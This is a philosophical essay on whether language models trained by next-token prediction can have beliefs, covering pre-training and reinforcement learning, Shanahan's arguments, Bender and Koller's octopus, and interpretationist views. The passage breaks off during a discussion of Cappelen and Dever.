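# Whether next-token prediction can produce beliefs in language models

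## Prediction, assertion and belief: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and much of what they write is phrased as fact. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether those statements express beliefs.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) illustrates the dispute with a simple example. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. It would be natural to say that both knew. Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, doubts that "knew" means the same thing in both cases, because of how BOT arrives at its answer.

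### How a model predicts

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, in advance. Most of the models released in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Tokens need not match units a reader would recognize. "Strawberry", for example, may be split into "str", "aw" and "berry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) attribute the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry" to this splitting, because the network receives code numbers for the pieces rather than the letters.

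Given any text, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the next token. After "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

The first and longest stage of training, pre-training, consists of making such predictions about existing text and correcting them. The loss measures the error in each prediction. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a training text contains the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", and the model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.60, "a" 0.15 and "Tanzania" 0.05 (pretend that each is a single token). The loss is −ln 0.60, or about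 0.51, if the next token is "Burundi", and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, if it is "Tanzania". An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have reduced the loss on this example. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and pre-training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The target in that calculation is whichever word appears in the text, even if it gets the facts about Rwanda wrong. If a hundred texts finish the sentence with the name of a country, eighty with "Burundi" and twenty, by mistake, with "Tanzania", a model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is more accurate about the geography, but its average loss is 0.93. Unless something earlier in the texts distinguishes those with the right answer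 from those with the wrong one, a model minimizes its loss by matching the frequencies, errors included.

### From a predictor to an assistant

Software generates text from a model by sampling. It draws one token at random from the distribution, weighted by probability, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) illustrates this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw might give "David". The network then runs on the question followed by "David", and the next draw might give "Fincher".

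The user can also change the probability of sampling each answer with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, "Burundi", with a probability of 0.60, is 12 times as likely as "Tanzania", with 0.05. At 0.5 it is 144 times as likely, and at 2 only about 3.5 times. So how often a model gives a certain answer depends partly on a setting outside the model.

A network trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it is poorly suited to conversation. Shanahan points out that a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially likely sequence of words, whereas a script with named speakers is. The designers of a system like BOT therefore put hidden text before Alice's question. This text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and includes a couple of sample questions with correct answers. BOT's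 name and a colon come after Alice's question, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. Separate software manages the turn-taking. Shanahan stresses the difference between this whole system and the "bare-bones" model inside it, which is just the architecture and the parameters, because a claim about belief might be true of one and false of the other.

Developers relied on hidden prompts more in 2022 than they do now. Today they rely mainly on post-training, which is any training after the text-prediction stage. Some post-training still uses next-token prediction, on example conversations that show the model how an assistant answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come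 from people's rankings, usually through a second model trained to imitate those rankings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as the dominant way to post-train models for reasoning.

The largest K2-Horizon model is an example of how developers now combine the stages of training. Its developers pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including records of AI agents at work. This "mid-training" is common, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports it for several frontier coding models. The developers then used reinforcement learning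 in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The model acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers merged the five resulting models into one and finished by training it on demonstrations.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning for a language model. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of one token, and the reward goes to the finished answer as a whole. Training raises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. They tried to teach several models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line learned it after some forty steps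 without progress. Another, which began at about 0.5%, never learned it because it almost never produced the line and so had almost no rewards to learn from. When near misses earned partial credit, training could instil behaviour that the base model almost never showed. With the all-or-nothing rewards usual for checkable tasks, then, reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among continuations that pre-training had already made possible, favouring those that succeed at the task.

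### Three things "next-token prediction" can mean

People who say that a language model only predicts the next token may be talking about its training task, the form of its output, or the process inside it. The description is more accurate for some of these than for others.

"Next-token prediction" describes the training task exactly in pre-training but is wrong for reinforcement learning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare the change to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adapting it to children's play. They argue that later training likewise gives a model a new function, such as answering questions. Shanahan (2022), by contrast, held that a fine-tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed towards what raters approve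 of. This is a fair account of training on human ratings, but it fits less well when a program checks a sum, because the reward then depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on raters' approval or frequencies in the training text. Shanahan's description still partly applies in that case, because the penalty for drifting keeps the model near its starting point.

As a description of output, "next-token prediction" fits nearly every language model at every stage, since the network still gives a probability for each token and the software still draws one token at a time. The description rules out very little, because one can break any probability distribution over whole documents into a chain of next-token probabilities. Generating a document token by token is therefore "*statistically* equivalent to full document generation", as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*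 (2025) puts it. After reinforcement learning, "prediction" is an odd word for these probabilities, because they give the odds that the system will write a certain token and don't forecast any existing text. The forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* makes this point well.

We can't tell what happens inside the network from its training task or output format. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, describes an example from research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In text of a fixed width, a line break is itself a token, so choosing where to end a line is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude tracks how many characters into the line it is as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares this with the expected length of the line by an operation like a rotation. Nobody could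 have inferred this from the training task. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that predicting tokens is all a model does from the fact that pre-training rewarded it for predicting tokens. A method for breaking lines is very different from a belief about Burundi, but whether a network contains anything like such a belief is also a question about the trained network, and we can't answer it by naming the training task.

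### What a belief is supposed to do

To believe something is to take it to be true, and people expect a belief to respond to evidence, support inference and guide action. If Bob believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, he should change his mind if a good atlas shows otherwise. He should also be ready to infer that Rwanda lies north of Burundi, and if he wants to drive from Rwanda to Burundi, he will head south. These are all matters of degree, and people fall short on each of them without ceasing to be believers. Shanahan puts the most weight on evidence. He thinks nothing counts as a belief about the world we share without the ability to update in light of evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein concentrate on whether a state tracks the truth and guides what its holder does.

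Beliefs also vary in strength, and a credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's output probabilities can't be read directly as its credences. Keeling and Street explain that the probabilities attach to tokens, which are bits of text, while a credence attaches to a proposition, which many different bits of text can express. In the example above, "Burundi" received a probability of 0.60, but part of the remaining probability went to "a", since the sentence might have continued "a small landlocked country". That continuation casts no doubt on Burundi.

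Knowledge is more demanding than belief. On the usual understanding Bob knows that Burundi is to the south only if it is true and he has adequate grounds for thinking so, whereas he could believe the same of Tanzania and simply be wrong. (There is a looser sense in which an encyclopedia contains knowledge. Shanahan happily grants that to language models, and it implies no believer.)

Having beliefs is also different from being conscious. Bob still has his beliefs about Burundi while he is asleep. Keeling and Street note that one can consistently hold that a language model has credences but could not have any experiences, and Grzankowski and colleagues count belief among the less demanding mental states for much the same reason. An argument that chatbots feel nothing therefore does not settle whether they have beliefs.

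What people say is the usual evidence of what they believe. When Bob answers Alice's question with "Burundi", he does so because he thinks that is the right answer and wants her to have it. He knows who is asking and expects her to rely on what he tells her, and she may hold it against him if he is wrong. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how closely assertion is tied to belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true of someone, but nobody can sensibly assert it about himself. Still, what people say is not conclusive evidence of belief, since they also lie, act and read aloud from scripts.

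BOT's reply has the same form as Bob's. Calling it an "apparent assertion" leaves open whether BOT is asserting anything. Grzankowski and colleagues think that coherent, knowledgeable conversation is a good reason to ascribe a mind, unless that reason is defeated. According to the superfluity argument, it is defeated because next-token prediction already fully explains the apparent assertion, which leaves no reason to assume a belief.

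### Three theories of belief

How one judges that argument depends a good deal on what one takes a belief to be.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what causes it, what other states it causes, and what behaviour it helps to produce. On this view, the material makes no difference, so neurons and computer chips could both fill the role. Keeling and Street regard functionalism, together with the idea that the role is computational, as the simplest way to make sense of machines having credences of the same kind as ours.

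According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if and only if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed the best-known versions, neither of which requires a separate internal state for each belief.

According to representationalism, to believe that Burundi lies south of Rwanda is to have an internal representation with that content, which plays the causal role of belief. A representationalist can accept nearly everything a functionalist says about that role, but holds that a system without such representations would have no beliefs, even if it talked exactly like a believer.

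An interpretationist can therefore judge largely from what a model writes and does, while a representationalist has to examine its internal workings, which is easier with a network than with a brain. As a model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and researchers can record all of them. A probe is a small separate model trained to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's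 activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

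## The argument that prediction makes belief superfluous

Grzankowski and colleagues present the superfluity argument in order to criticise it, and they attribute the version about belief to nobody in particular. They also name two conditions that any such argument has to meet, which appear here as premises 3 and 4. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A model's apparent assertions are a reason to think it has beliefs only if no better explanation makes the beliefs unnecessary.
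2. Next-token prediction fully explains every apparent assertion that a language model produces.
3. The explanation by prediction competes with the explanation by belief, so that anyone who accepts one must reject the other.
4. The explanation by prediction is better, because it assumes less.
5. Therefore a model's apparent assertions give us no reason to think it has beliefs.

Suppose BOT answers Alice's question with "Burundi". According to the argument, BOT produced the word because it was a probable continuation, and adding that BOT believes the answer explains nothing further. Similarly, when an actor shouts that the castle is on fire, the script explains the line, and the audience doesn't conclude that he believes it. But the script makes belief unnecessary to the explanation only because the actor would have shouted the line whatever he thought about the castle. It is less clear that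 prediction makes belief unnecessary, since a belief might be part of how a model predicts, much as a person's thoughts and her neural activity can both explain what she does.

Even if the argument shows that apparent assertions are no evidence of belief, there may be evidence of another kind, for instance in the network's activations. Grzankowski and colleagues describe superfluity arguments as the mirror image of arguments that some mental state is indispensable for explaining a behaviour. So if a model did something that nobody could explain without attributing beliefs to it, premise 2 might still be true of its small talk but would be false as a general claim.

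### Four kinds of debunking argument

Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument "etiological", meaning that it uses the causal history of a model, or of its output, to undermine the inference from behaviour to a mind. Some such arguments start from how developers trained the model, and others from how the finished model works. They also differ in how much they try to prove, as the examples in this table show.

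| | Superfluity: we don't need the mental state to explain the behaviour | Exclusion: the mental state could not be the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts about training** | *Conscious experience.* Models report experiences, but training on text in which people describe theirs fully explains the reports. | *Understanding.* Models write coherent text, but only a history of communicating with other speakers, and working out what they intend, yields understanding. |
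| **Facts about how the model works** | *Belief.* Models produce apparent assertions, but successful next-token prediction fully explains them. | *Pain.* Models treat stipulated pain in a game as something to avoid, but their outputs come from matrix multiplication, a disembodied process, and only embodied systems can feel pain. |

Under the superfluity argument, a belief could still in principle have explained what BOT said. An exclusion argument rules this out, so it needs the stronger premise that language models lack something every believer must have. Shanahan's paper contains both kinds of argument, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

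### Shanahan's three prompts and the category mistake

The best support for premise 2 comes from Shanahan, whose 2022 paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. He considers three prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first completion gives a fact about the physical world, the second gives a fact about an imaginary world, and the third only completes a phrase from a rhyme. Shanahan says that we are really asking the model the same question each time, which is what words are likely to come next given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public body of English text. The differences between the completions matter a great deal to us, but they are invisible at the level of what the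 model does.

This is a persuasive description of the task, since it covers all three prompts without mentioning the Moon. However, it would also describe a woman playing a game of finishing famous lines, and she would still believe that Armstrong walked on the Moon and that Frodo never existed. Similarly, a network might process fact, fiction and rhyme differently internally, even though the same description covers all three.

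Shanahan then makes a stronger point. He accepts that a model "knows", in some sense, which words tend to follow which. But he argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda, and he calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake". He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

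He is right that knowing about the words is different from knowing about the countries, since a model predicts best by matching the errors in its training text, and those errors don't change where Burundi is. But a system that knows about the words might also know about the countries, as Bob presumably does. The charge is a good objection to the claim that predicting the word simply *is* knowing the geography, but not to the claim that a network predicts the word partly because it has learned some geography.

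### What Bob can do and BOT can't

In Shanahan's story, Alice turns to BOT only because Bob is often wrong about such things. But Bob can find out whether he is wrong by going to look, consulting a book or Wikipedia, asking someone knowledgeable, thinking it through or arguing about it with friends. These methods all rely on agreed standards outside himself. The bare-bones model has no such standards to apply, and it doesn't treat a sequence of words that states a fact as special in the way we do. Shanahan concludes that the model has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a complete dialogue system such as BOT has beliefs, but his answer for a simple one is "surely still 'no'", because it doesn't inhabit the world that human speakers share and so can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways they do.

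The argument now rules out belief on the grounds that BOT lacks the access to a shared world that a believer needs. It also depends more on the finished system than on its training. Shanahan imagines making an ordinary language model entirely from human ratings, starting from random strings of tokens and using an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time. He concludes that the final product matters more than the process that produced it when we think about how a model functions.

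Shanahan makes a similar point about the network alone by comparing it with an encyclopedia. If Alice remarked that Wikipedia knew Burundi was south of Rwanda, she would be speaking figuratively, although Wikipedia does contain the information. Shanahan thinks it would also be figurative to say that a bare-bones model knows something, even if the model encodes everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. The comparison shows that storing information isn't enough for belief. But a network, unlike an encyclopedia, uses what it has stored to compute responses to sentences that nobody has written before, and the dispute is about that use.

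### The claim that experiments can test

Shanahan anticipated the objection that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. Neural networks can approximate any computable function, and the best way to predict text may involve such mechanisms. He replies that these mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the word sequences that the model predicts. Much of his paper is about the proper use of words, but this claim is about what happens inside a network, and experiments can test at least one version of it.

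If "sensitive" means able to go and check, the claim is true of a network that has no camera or web browser, and no measurement of its activations could refute it. But then the claim doesn't rule out much, since Bob keeps his beliefs about Burundi while he is locked in a dark room and can't check anything. To exclude every internal mechanism in advance, Shanahan needs the stronger claim that no state in the network varies with whether a sentence is true, as opposed to how likely it is. Researchers can look for such a state using sentences whose truth doesn't match their likelihood, such as popular misconceptions, and then alter the state to see whether the output changes.

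Shanahan was more open-minded about reasoning. An inference can be valid even if its words are made up, so a lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out that a model reasons. He thought that to trust a model's arguments fully, one would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism faithful to logic. He therefore treated reasoning as something researchers might find inside a network, but he ruled out sensitivity to truth on general grounds, because a network has nothing outside itself to check its words against.

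### The 2024 clarification and the ranking of systems

Some readers, including Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, took Shanahan to be saying that chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. He rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), but admits that several of his sentences invited it. For example, he had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now wishes he had written "cast as". Following Wittgenstein's later work, he prefers to ask how we should use words rather than make claims about what things really are. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model that says something, even when it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing.

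So Shanahan doesn't endorse the superfluity argument, though he supplied much of its best material. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he had already disclaimed any "metaphysical fact of the matter" about what a system really has. But the sentence about sensitivity to truth is harder to read as advice on vocabulary, and he doesn't single it out for correction.

Shanahan does rank systems by how much caution the word "belief" needs. The bare-bones model needs the most. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and Shanahan thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. Next is the simple chatbot. It is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" somebody wrote a certain paper, and much easier than saying what its weights predispose it to emit. But if you ask it whether a nearby pot is full of water, it can't go and look. Shanahan thinks the word "belief"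 was originally used for situations like that, in which somebody finds something out and then talks and acts differently. After chatbots come models that take in images, then systems that can retrieve web pages or run code. Systems with a body, such as a robot or an avatar in a simulated world, need the least caution.

Agents in 2026 typically combine images with tools, which puts them one step below the top. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and revises its explanation of the bug has found something out and changed what it says and does. This is quite close to looking in the pot, although the agent inspected a file.

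Shanahan's older reservations apply only in part to such agents. In 2022 he warned that a model shown a picture of a dog might be responding to the kennel, because it had learned only that certain words and images go together. He also thought that when Alice checks Wikipedia, more happens than an update to a distribution of words in her head, since she lives among other speakers. He was cautious even about the robot SayCan, because it used language for so little. Its language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module judged which of them were possible. Today's agents use language for far more than that, but they didn't learn it by living with other speakers. His firm "no" was about a simple system that could only talk, so applying it to today's agents requires further argument.

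### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

Shanahan took no stand on whether models' words have meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on the form of language, its marks or sounds, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and *i* is the communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. The intents concern things outside language, but a model trained on text receives only the expressions.

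Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, O has no idea what a coconut is and repeats something B used to say: "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot help her. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same plea.

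Bender and Koller's octopus argument appears in the table above as an exclusion argument based on training. It differs from the superfluity argument because it concerns meaning and communicative intent rather than belief, and because it makes a different prediction. Someone who thinks belief is superfluous can accept that a model will talk flawlessly forever. Bender and Koller expected the octopus, O, to be found out, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up.

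Later models have undermined that expectation. According to a comment on the forum post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, the 2020 paper claimed that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Models trained only on text could soon do sums of that size. Today's assistants can also give sensible advice about catapults, but they are a less direct test because Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They allowed that other data could supply some meaning. They counted even unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, as a partial connection to something beyond form, provided that the learner can interpret them. Most current assistants fall outside their claim because of post-training and training on images.

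It isn't obvious what the story implies about belief. The octopus is clever and presumably has many beliefs about the sea and about which signals follow which, but it has none about coconuts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that Bender and Koller were asking about understanding language, not about internal representations of the world, but it also shows how to extend their argument. On the extended argument, a model trained only on text has no suitable causal contact with coconuts, so it can't represent them. If a belief about coconuts has to represent coconuts, the model can't have one, and the same would apply to beliefs about Burundi.

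*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's reasoning "straightforward and convincing" under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether text is as cut off from the world as their octopus story assumes. It reviews evidence that the internal spaces models learn from text share structure with those learned from images and sound, and with brain signals. It concludes that statistics from text alone can implicitly encode some grounding. If so, the octopus could learn more about coconuts than Bender and Koller supposed, but it would still have to infer what A wants from the words, which is what they mean by understanding.

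Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as part of a wider warning about the environmental harm, biased data and misleading output of ever larger models. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that statistically mimics text without understanding it. They held that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form, and that people "impute meaning where there is none". In a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, Bender and colleagues add that the text isn't based on any "model of the world" or any picture of what the reader is thinking, because a language model's training involves no exchange of thoughts with anyone. This is another claim about what is inside the network, and the nature of the data doesn't settle it. A model might come to represent people's states of mind because doing so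 helps to predict what they write.

### Who defends these views now

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the recent work that bears most directly on belief, argues that developers train language models "from start to finish" to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models have must be about statistical correlations between tokens in the training data. It contrasts a woman, Sita, who answers a question because of what she believes and because she wants to answer sincerely, with a model that calculates how closely tokens are related and selects the next one. "From start to finish" is no longer accurate for models that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. The argument also assumes that a belief must be about the task that produced it, but a pupil who studies geography purely to get good marks still forms beliefs about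 places such as Rwanda.

Bender maintains her position in her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), where she argues that "the meaning is not in the text". In one of her examples, a person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. The person replies, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the friend answers, "I didn't say that." Vocabulary and grammar give a listener only the conventional meaning of the words. The rest depends on common sense and on reasoning about the other person, and Bender regards communication as something that people do jointly.

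Bender comes closer to the superfluity argument in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though there she is writing about reasoning. She says that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from its scores on finite tests and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its outputs. She offers the alternative hypothesis that the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, which people interpret as reasoning. Her demand for a theory is reasonable, but it applies to the alternative too, because "modeling the distribution of word forms" describes a task that a system might carry out with or without reasoning.

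Bender also objects to the idea that the brain is a computer. People once described the nervous system as hydraulic machinery and later as a kind of piano, and she thinks the computer is one more metaphor taken from the technology of the day. The most common reply to premise 3 treats prediction and belief in a model as two levels of description, like neurons and thoughts in a person. Someone who shares Bender's doubts won't accept that comparison without an argument.

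Other present-day objections are about how people talk about AI. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that a chatbot doesn't actually answer questions or make mistakes. They think words for communicating imply an ability and a wish to communicate, and that using them for chatbots encourages misplaced trust and hides the responsibility of the people who build and use these systems. Their follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), recommends describing what people use a system to do. Writing for the campaign group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) add in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that talk of AI thinking and deciding helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation. These may be good reasons to choose words carefully, but they would be just as good if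 models did have beliefs, so they aren't evidence of whether models have any.

Bender and Inie also quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The same standard is fair for belief, and a network might meet it.

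## The view that a pattern of behaviour is enough for belief

McDermott wanted evidence that a label like "UNDERSTAND" was useful. Interpretationists apply a similar test to "belief" by asking whether attributing beliefs to a system helps to predict what it does. Of the three theories of belief, theirs is probably the easiest for a language model to satisfy, and critics think it is too easy.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

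Dennett described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, you calculate its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its makers intended, and you trace the program. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, if you assume that it wants to win and believes your bishop is attacking its queen, you can predict that it will probably move the queen. Only the intentional stance is quick enough to use during a game.

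For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that Dennett denied that this makes beliefs a useful fiction. He held that the stance works because it picks out "real patterns" that we would otherwise miss. Roughly, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even if it has exceptions. Suppose 1,000 squares in a row alternate between black and white, except in ten places. Listing every colour takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the ten exceptions takes little more than 100, since the position of each exception takes about 10 bits. Similarly, someone who tracked every particle in Bob's body but had no concept of belief would miss that Bob gives the same answer about Burundi by phone, by letter and by pointing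 at a map.

Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a stranger whose language nobody else knows. What the stranger says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, so the interpreter has to work out both together. Davidson's solution was charity, which means assuming that the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of him. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, given every physical fact about him. Lewis answered, roughly, that Karl has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of him as a rational agent. But Lewis was also a functionalist, and took a belief to be an inner state with the right causes and effects.

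A chatbot writes in our languages, which makes it easier to interpret than the stranger Davidson describes. But Davidson's interpreter can see what the stranger is looking at when he speaks, and a model that handles only text isn't looking at anything, which makes it harder to interpret.

### Predicting what a model will write

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models and say that a good explanation should be accurate, powerful and tractable. A powerful explanation makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and a tractable one makes its predictions easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. Explaining a friend's trip to the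 café by her desire for coffee is less accurate than an explanation from atomic physics, but far easier to use.

Suppose you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about Lu. The model might say that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Its training data and weights explain these answers, but nobody can derive the answers from them by hand. It is much easier to predict the answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has ordinary beliefs about such professors. This can help even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model contradicted itself about everything, these predictions would fail, and an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

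A rival explanation, that the model writes whatever people usually write about French historians, is nearly as easy to use. Such rivals arise because interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, according to which to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P, and one's other beliefs, were true. BOT's answer "Burundi" fits a belief that Burundi is to the south and a desire to inform Alice. It also fits a belief that Tanzania is to the south and a desire to mislead her, or a belief that "Burundi" is the most likely word and a desire to write likely words.

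Further behaviour would soon count against the hypothesis that BOT wants to mislead Alice, for instance if it also planned her a route that got her to Burundi. The hypothesis that BOT wants to write likely words is harder to rule out, because its defender can call any output likely after the fact. But nobody can use it to predict what BOT will write without first working out which words are likely, and often the easiest way to do that is to ask what a person who believed Burundi was to the south would write.

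### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald's second argument, which doesn't start from interpretationism, challenges a view they call bibliotechnism. This is a version of the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, so their words can have only second-hand meaning. For example, a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biography's author did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

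Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences aren't a problem for bibliotechnism. A program that swaps the names in sentences people have written might print "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it means something, because its words and structure come from people who meant something by them.

New names are a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe him or her under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. From there the argument runs as follows:

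1. "Marion Starlight", in this text, refers to Robespierre.
2. Nobody used the name for Robespierre in the training data, so the model's use can't have inherited its reference from there.
3. No other human intention explains the reference.
4. On the standard theory of naming, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something.
5. So we have some reason to think that the model had such an intention, and the beliefs and desires that go with it.

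Most of the argument concerns the third step. Human raters can't be the source of the meaning if, as Lederman and Mahowald expect, models that nobody has rated can do the task too. The developers can't be the source either, since a team might build the same network just to measure the probabilities of sentences. The user is ruled out because a random text generator could happen to produce the prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider the remaining candidate, the readers, the most promising. But a reader could also find a sentence about Shakespeare in marks that the wind left in the sand, or learn of coming rain from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain", and neither the marks nor the croak means anything in English.

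The first step is the easiest to reject, because one can hold that the words a model learned from people get their meaning from those people, while the new names it makes up only seem to refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. Still, their example shows a gap in the superfluity argument. Next-token prediction may explain why the words "Marion Starlight" appeared, but not why they refer to Robespierre, if they do.

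### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*. In a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes, they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then argue that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief, so ChatGPT has beliefs. They insist that they aren't functionalists, and they don't define belief by behaviour. They compare seeing that ChatGPT understood a question to seeing that a friend understood it.

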